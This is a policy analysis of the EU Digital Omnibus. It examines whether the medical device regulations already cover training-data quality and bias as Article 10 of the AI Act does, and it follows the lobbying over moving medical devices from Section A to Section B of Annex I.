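The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the change to the definition of personal data that MedTech Europe had called "critically important". According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council would keep the current definition and add an amendment on pseudonymisation. An earlier draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), shows that governments were working on how to treat coded data that a company passes to someone who can identify the people concerned.

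The Council had moved away from the Commission's definition early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research.

In April, member states opposed Article 88c, on legitimate interests, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. By October, the Council had accepted a version of it, now numbered Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, called the result "digital expropriation" and argued that companies' interests would automatically override people's rights. According to noyb, the Council added only references to the existing right to object and companies' existing duties, and required no new safeguards. If so, the text is close to MedTech Europe's request not to list specific measures.

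The override may not be automatic. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new article as allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR, which already requires them to weigh their interests against people's rights. The dispute also matters less for hospital scans, which need an Article 9 exception anyway, than for the chats and social media posts that noyb mentions.

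None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen, and negotiations with the Council would follow. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. Until the institutions agree, manufacturers have to train their systems under the existing GDPR, which relies on consent, national research laws and truly anonymous data.

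## Do the medical device rules already cover data quality and bias?

The medical device rules partly cover data quality and bias. The MDR and IVDR require sound evidence about the finished product, gathered from patients like those it is meant for. They contain little about the data used to build the product, and they do not expressly require manufacturers to check whether the software works less well for some groups of patients.

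MedTech Europe at first took a different view, that existing laws were adequate. In September 2020, before the AI Act was proposed, it responded to the Commission's early plans by arguing that the MDR and IVDR already covered the safety and effectiveness of medical software, and that the GDPR covered privacy and security (MedTech Europe, 2020). It wanted any new AI law to leave these subjects out for medical device software. In its view, legislation would be justified only if a review of the sector found "a material risk or gap", and even then it preferred to amend existing laws.

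The response lists eight kinds of risk, from safety and usability to cybersecurity and software changes, and names the existing rules for each. Neither training data nor bias is among them. For data governance and diversity, it refers readers to a paper MedTech Europe wrote in November 2019. MedTech Europe therefore claimed that the existing rules were adequate without testing the claim on training data and bias, the two subjects central to Article 10.

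### What device law requires of clinical data

Article 61 MDR requires the manufacturer to confirm a device's safety and performance with sufficient clinical evidence. The manufacturer decides how much evidence is enough and must justify that decision in view of the device and its intended purpose. It can use published studies, its own clinical investigations and, under certain conditions, data on an equivalent device.

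Article 56 IVDR divides the evaluation of laboratory diagnostics into three parts. For example, a manufacturer of software that detects a cancer marker in blood samples has to show that the marker is linked to the cancer (scientific validity), that the product measures the marker accurately (analytical performance), and that the results correctly identify patients who have the disease (clinical performance).

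The annexes come closest to Article 10. Under Annex XV MDR, the plan for a clinical investigation must describe how well the participants represent the target population. For studies that use stored samples or patient registries, Annex XIII IVDR requires the manufacturer to describe how reliable and representative the data are, and to use a suitable method to establish each patient's true condition. The last requirement resembles Article 10's provisions on correct labels.

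Under the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of each regulation, software must work reliably and in line with its intended use, and the manufacturer must develop it according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the state of the art in AI now includes careful selection of training data. But Annex I does not mention training data, so how careful the manufacturer must be depends on what each notified body expects.

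The MDR does mention bias, but in a narrower sense. Annex XV requires studies to be designed to minimise bias, for example by assigning patients to groups at random, so that they measure the device fairly. But a well-designed study can give an accurate overall result even if the software works badly for some patients.

### What Article 10 adds

| Subject | MDR and IVDR | Article 10 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
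| Representative data | Required for clinical evidence | Required for training, validation and testing data |
| Correct diagnoses or labels | Required for the studies used as evidence | Required, as far as possible, for all three kinds of data |
| Origin and preparation of training data | No specific rule | Governance practices must cover both |
| Differences between patient groups | No express duty to search for them | Duty to examine data for harmful or discriminatory bias and address it |
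| Proof of clinical benefit | Required | Not covered |

The overlap is greatest for testing data. If the participants in a clinical investigation match the intended patients, and the manufacturer kept the participants' scans out of development, the same data can support compliance with both the medical device rules and the AI Act. Article 8(2) of the AI Act allows manufacturers to combine the testing, so they don't have to run a second study.

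The difference is clearest for training data. Suppose the manufacturer of the cancer software trained it on 20,000 scans, of which only 200 (1%) came from an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the patients. In the earlier example, the software detected 90.9% of cancers overall but only 70% in that group. If the manufacturer's evaluation plan set a minimum of 88% overall, the software would pass.

A thorough notified body might ask for results by ethnic origin, but the device regulations do not expressly require them. Article 10 of the AI Act does require manufacturers to look for such a bias. Annex IV also requires them to document where the training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. Those records would show the shortage of scans, a likely cause of the gap.

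A strong clinical study is better evidence of safety than any description of a training set, so a manufacturer might argue, with some reason, that only the finished product matters. But clinical studies are often too small to measure performance in every group, and they can repeat a flaw in the training data. For example, if one hospital puts a mark on the scans of patients with suspected cancer, the model may learn to recognise the mark, and a study at the same hospital would make the software look better than it is. Examining the training scans could expose the problem.

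The official guidance, MDCG 2025-6, treats the AI Act and the medical device rules as complementary, so good clinical evidence does not exempt a manufacturer from Article 10 of the AI Act. Published in June 2025, it is a joint document of the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the national device authorities, and the AI Board, which represents the member states on the AI Act.

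The European Parliament and Council took the same view in 2026, writing in recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus on AI that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, including bias, and complements product laws "without duplicating them". That is right about training data and the search for bias, but the AI Act does partly duplicate product laws on testing data.

### Do the duties apply during clinical studies?

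MedTech Europe has a stronger case on devices still in clinical studies. If the AI Act applied in full during a study, the manufacturer would need to complete an approval procedure before collecting the evidence needed for that procedure.

The problem arises because the MDR excludes investigational devices from its definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", while the AI Act has no such exclusion, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user "for first use" for its intended purpose. A hospital's use of the cancer software on patients in a study might meet that definition.

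Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Article 60 of the original Act set out a separate procedure for such tests, but only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Most AI medical devices are high-risk under Annex I, so neither the exemption nor the procedure covered their real-world tests.

In its March 2026 consultation response, MedTech Europe acknowledged that MDCG guidance "has helped address this misalignment in practice". But such guidance does not bind the courts, so the association still asked lawmakers to explicitly exclude devices under study.

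The Omnibus partly solves MedTech Europe's problem. It extends Article 60 to products covered by Annex I, without affecting other EU or national rules on real-world testing, but leaves the definitions and Article 2(8) unchanged. MedTech Europe had warned that this approach could subject a study to two sets of rules. For example, Article 60 of the original Act limited tests to six months, with one possible extension of another six, while a study that follows cancer patients may take years.

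An explicit exclusion would have reduced patient protection little, because the MDR and IVDR already regulate these studies and the manufacturer would still have to satisfy Article 10 before selling the device.

### The request to move devices to Section B

In March 2026 MedTech Europe made a larger request, asking lawmakers to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. Because the two device regulations are in Section A, the high-risk duties apply directly to AI devices. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, those duties take effect only through rules adopted under the sector's own legislation.

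Its main reason was duplication. Olbrechts gave the example of pathology software for detecting cancer, which must already demonstrate clinical validity under the MDR. He argued that a separate assessment of the AI component would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". This overstates the problem, because the AI Act does not require a separate approval, and Article 10 adds checks on the data.

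Other complaints about duplication are better founded. Notified bodies need a separate designation under the AI Act. The two laws also use different terms to define when a changed product needs a new assessment, which matters each time a manufacturer retrains its software. MedTech Europe pointed out that AI specialists are scarce, but moving to Section B would not reduce the need for them if notified bodies still had to examine training data. Olbrechts accepted that not all notified bodies have the necessary skills today.

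MedTech Europe assured lawmakers that after the move, AI devices "would still remain fully subject to the AI Act's requirements", including data governance. Article 2(2) of the Act contradicts this. For high-risk systems in Section B products, it applies only:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the systems as high-risk
- Article 60a, on real-world testing
- Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws.

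It also allows Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, to apply once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements, but Article 10 is not on the list. Under Recital 27 of the Omnibus, the sectoral laws are to incorporate equivalent requirements "in due course". MedTech Europe's assurance therefore describes what it hopes future device rules will contain, which the move itself would not guarantee.

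Olbrechts came close to conceding this in April, when he shared critics' concern about a period in which neither set of rules clearly applied and called for specific AI requirements in Annex I of the device regulations, with clear application dates. MedTech Europe had warned in its March paper that late guidance could lock companies into "training‑data decisions that may later prove difficult to reverse". A move to Section B would increase that risk because it would replace the known text of Article 10 with rules nobody has written yet.

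### Would manufacturers keep the permission to test for bias?

Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data for bias checks, is also missing from the list in Article 2(2). On a plain reading, the manufacturer of a Section B device could no longer rely on Article 4a, and neither could a hospital that wanted to check the device on its own patients. Both would need another exception in the GDPR, such as explicit consent.

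Future device rules might not restore the permission. When provisions of this kind refer to the AI Act, they usually refer to Chapter III, Section 2, which contains the requirements for high-risk systems. The old permission, Article 10(5), was in that section, but its replacement is in Chapter I. The Commission could therefore copy every requirement in Section 2 into device law without including the permission.

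The Commission might also lack the power to add a permission to use data on patients' ethnic origin. It would adopt the new device requirements through delegated acts, which can change only non-essential parts of a law. Such a permission affects patients' fundamental rights, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to write it into the MDR and IVDR themselves.

MedTech Europe strongly supported Article 4a and asked for the move to Section B in the same paper, but did not explain how the two requests fit together. The move would undo the benefit of Article 4a for most AI devices unless lawmakers dealt with the permission separately.

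### How the Council's position prevailed

Parliament supported the move on 26 March 2026, when it adopted the amendments published as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Amendment 44 would have removed Section A and moved its laws to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by a Portuguese technology institute, so the change would have affected more than medical devices.

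Two days before the vote, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* had urged members of Parliament to reject the change. The paper, by three academics who work on law, ethics and technology, argued that device law does not fully address biased training data or unequal results between patient groups, and that safeguards would depend on future acts with no guaranteed timing or scope. Both points are consistent with the legal texts.

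They were less convincing when they argued that keeping devices in Section A would make the safeguards apply immediately, because the high-risk duties had not yet started.

The Council wanted to keep the AI Act directly applicable. MedTech Europe and the industry associations COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE lobbied Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. MedTech Europe later reported that an attempt to reach a deal failed on 28 April. On 7 May, the negotiators agreed on a deal that kept medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe acknowledged in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought".

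The same statement repeated the 2020 argument that adding the AI Act to device law "does not raise the bar". This is hard to reconcile with what Olbrechts wrote a month earlier, when he welcomed the fact that Parliament had not deleted the AI-specific safeguards. If those safeguards are worth keeping, they must add something to the current device rules.

Lawmakers did move machinery to Section B, which MedTech Europe attributed to sustained pressure from Germany, but they attached conditions in recital 42. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules and give a consistent level of protection. To avoid a legal gap, those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties for products start. Using the same arrangement for medical devices would answer much of the criticism about timing, but the provisions it copies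 do not include Article 4a.

Device manufacturers received a smaller concession in the new Article 2(13). It allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 10, where a Section A law provides equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products, duties and conditions in delegated acts.

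Manufacturers have a reasonable case that the AI Act duplicates device law where the clinical evidence rules already require representative test data. Their case is weak for the origin of training data and the search for bias, since device law has no equivalent duties. Manufacturers would also keep the permission to use sensitive data, because Article 2(13) leaves Article 4a untouched.

The Omnibus makes it easier for notified bodies to obtain their second designation by letting them submit a single application where device law provides for one. Existing device bodies may also assess AI devices, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the amendment entered into force. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the new duties begin.

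### The same dispute in the device reform

On 16 December 2025, a month after it presented the Omnibus, the Commission proposed a separate reform of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, which would move both regulations to Section B. After the May deal, MedTech Europe turned to this reform as its next opportunity to secure that move.

Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said the likely effect would be to move the AI Act's requirements into Annex I of the device regulations, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The proposed wording, reproduced in a German Medical Association position paper on the reform (2026), is weaker than that. New Article 5(7) MDR would allow the Commission to amend Annex I but would not oblige it to. If the Commission did adopt rules for AI devices, Article 5(8) would require it to "take into account" Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.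 The clauses set no deadline.

Suppose the reform took effect in January 2028 and the Commission adopted its AI requirements in 2030. Article 10 would never have applied to medical devices, and for those two years the manufacturer of the cancer software would have no specific legal duty to document its training data or look for bias. The MDR's clinical evidence rules would still apply.

The German Medical Association supports the aims of the reform but wants lawmakers either to drop the move or to write the AI requirements into the MDR itself. If they keep the Commission's approach, it asks for future rules to "include" the requirements instead of taking them into account, and for the move to be delayed until those rules are in force. Olbrechts made a similar request, so doctors and industry agree at least that there should be no gap.

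The doctors also object to the loss of hospitals' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. One of these duties requires a hospital that controls a system's input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Good training data would not protect patients if a hospital used the cancer software on images from an old scanner that the manufacturer had excluded. The MDR has no equivalent to the AI Act's "deployer", so it has no obvious place for this duty.

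The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This warning suggests that the exemption for devices survived the vote. TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest in independent testing, but the German doctors, who do not sell such tests, gave the same warning about the exemption.

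Despite the committee's vote, the MDR and IVDR remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on the reform, so manufacturers have to prepare for Article 10 as it stands.
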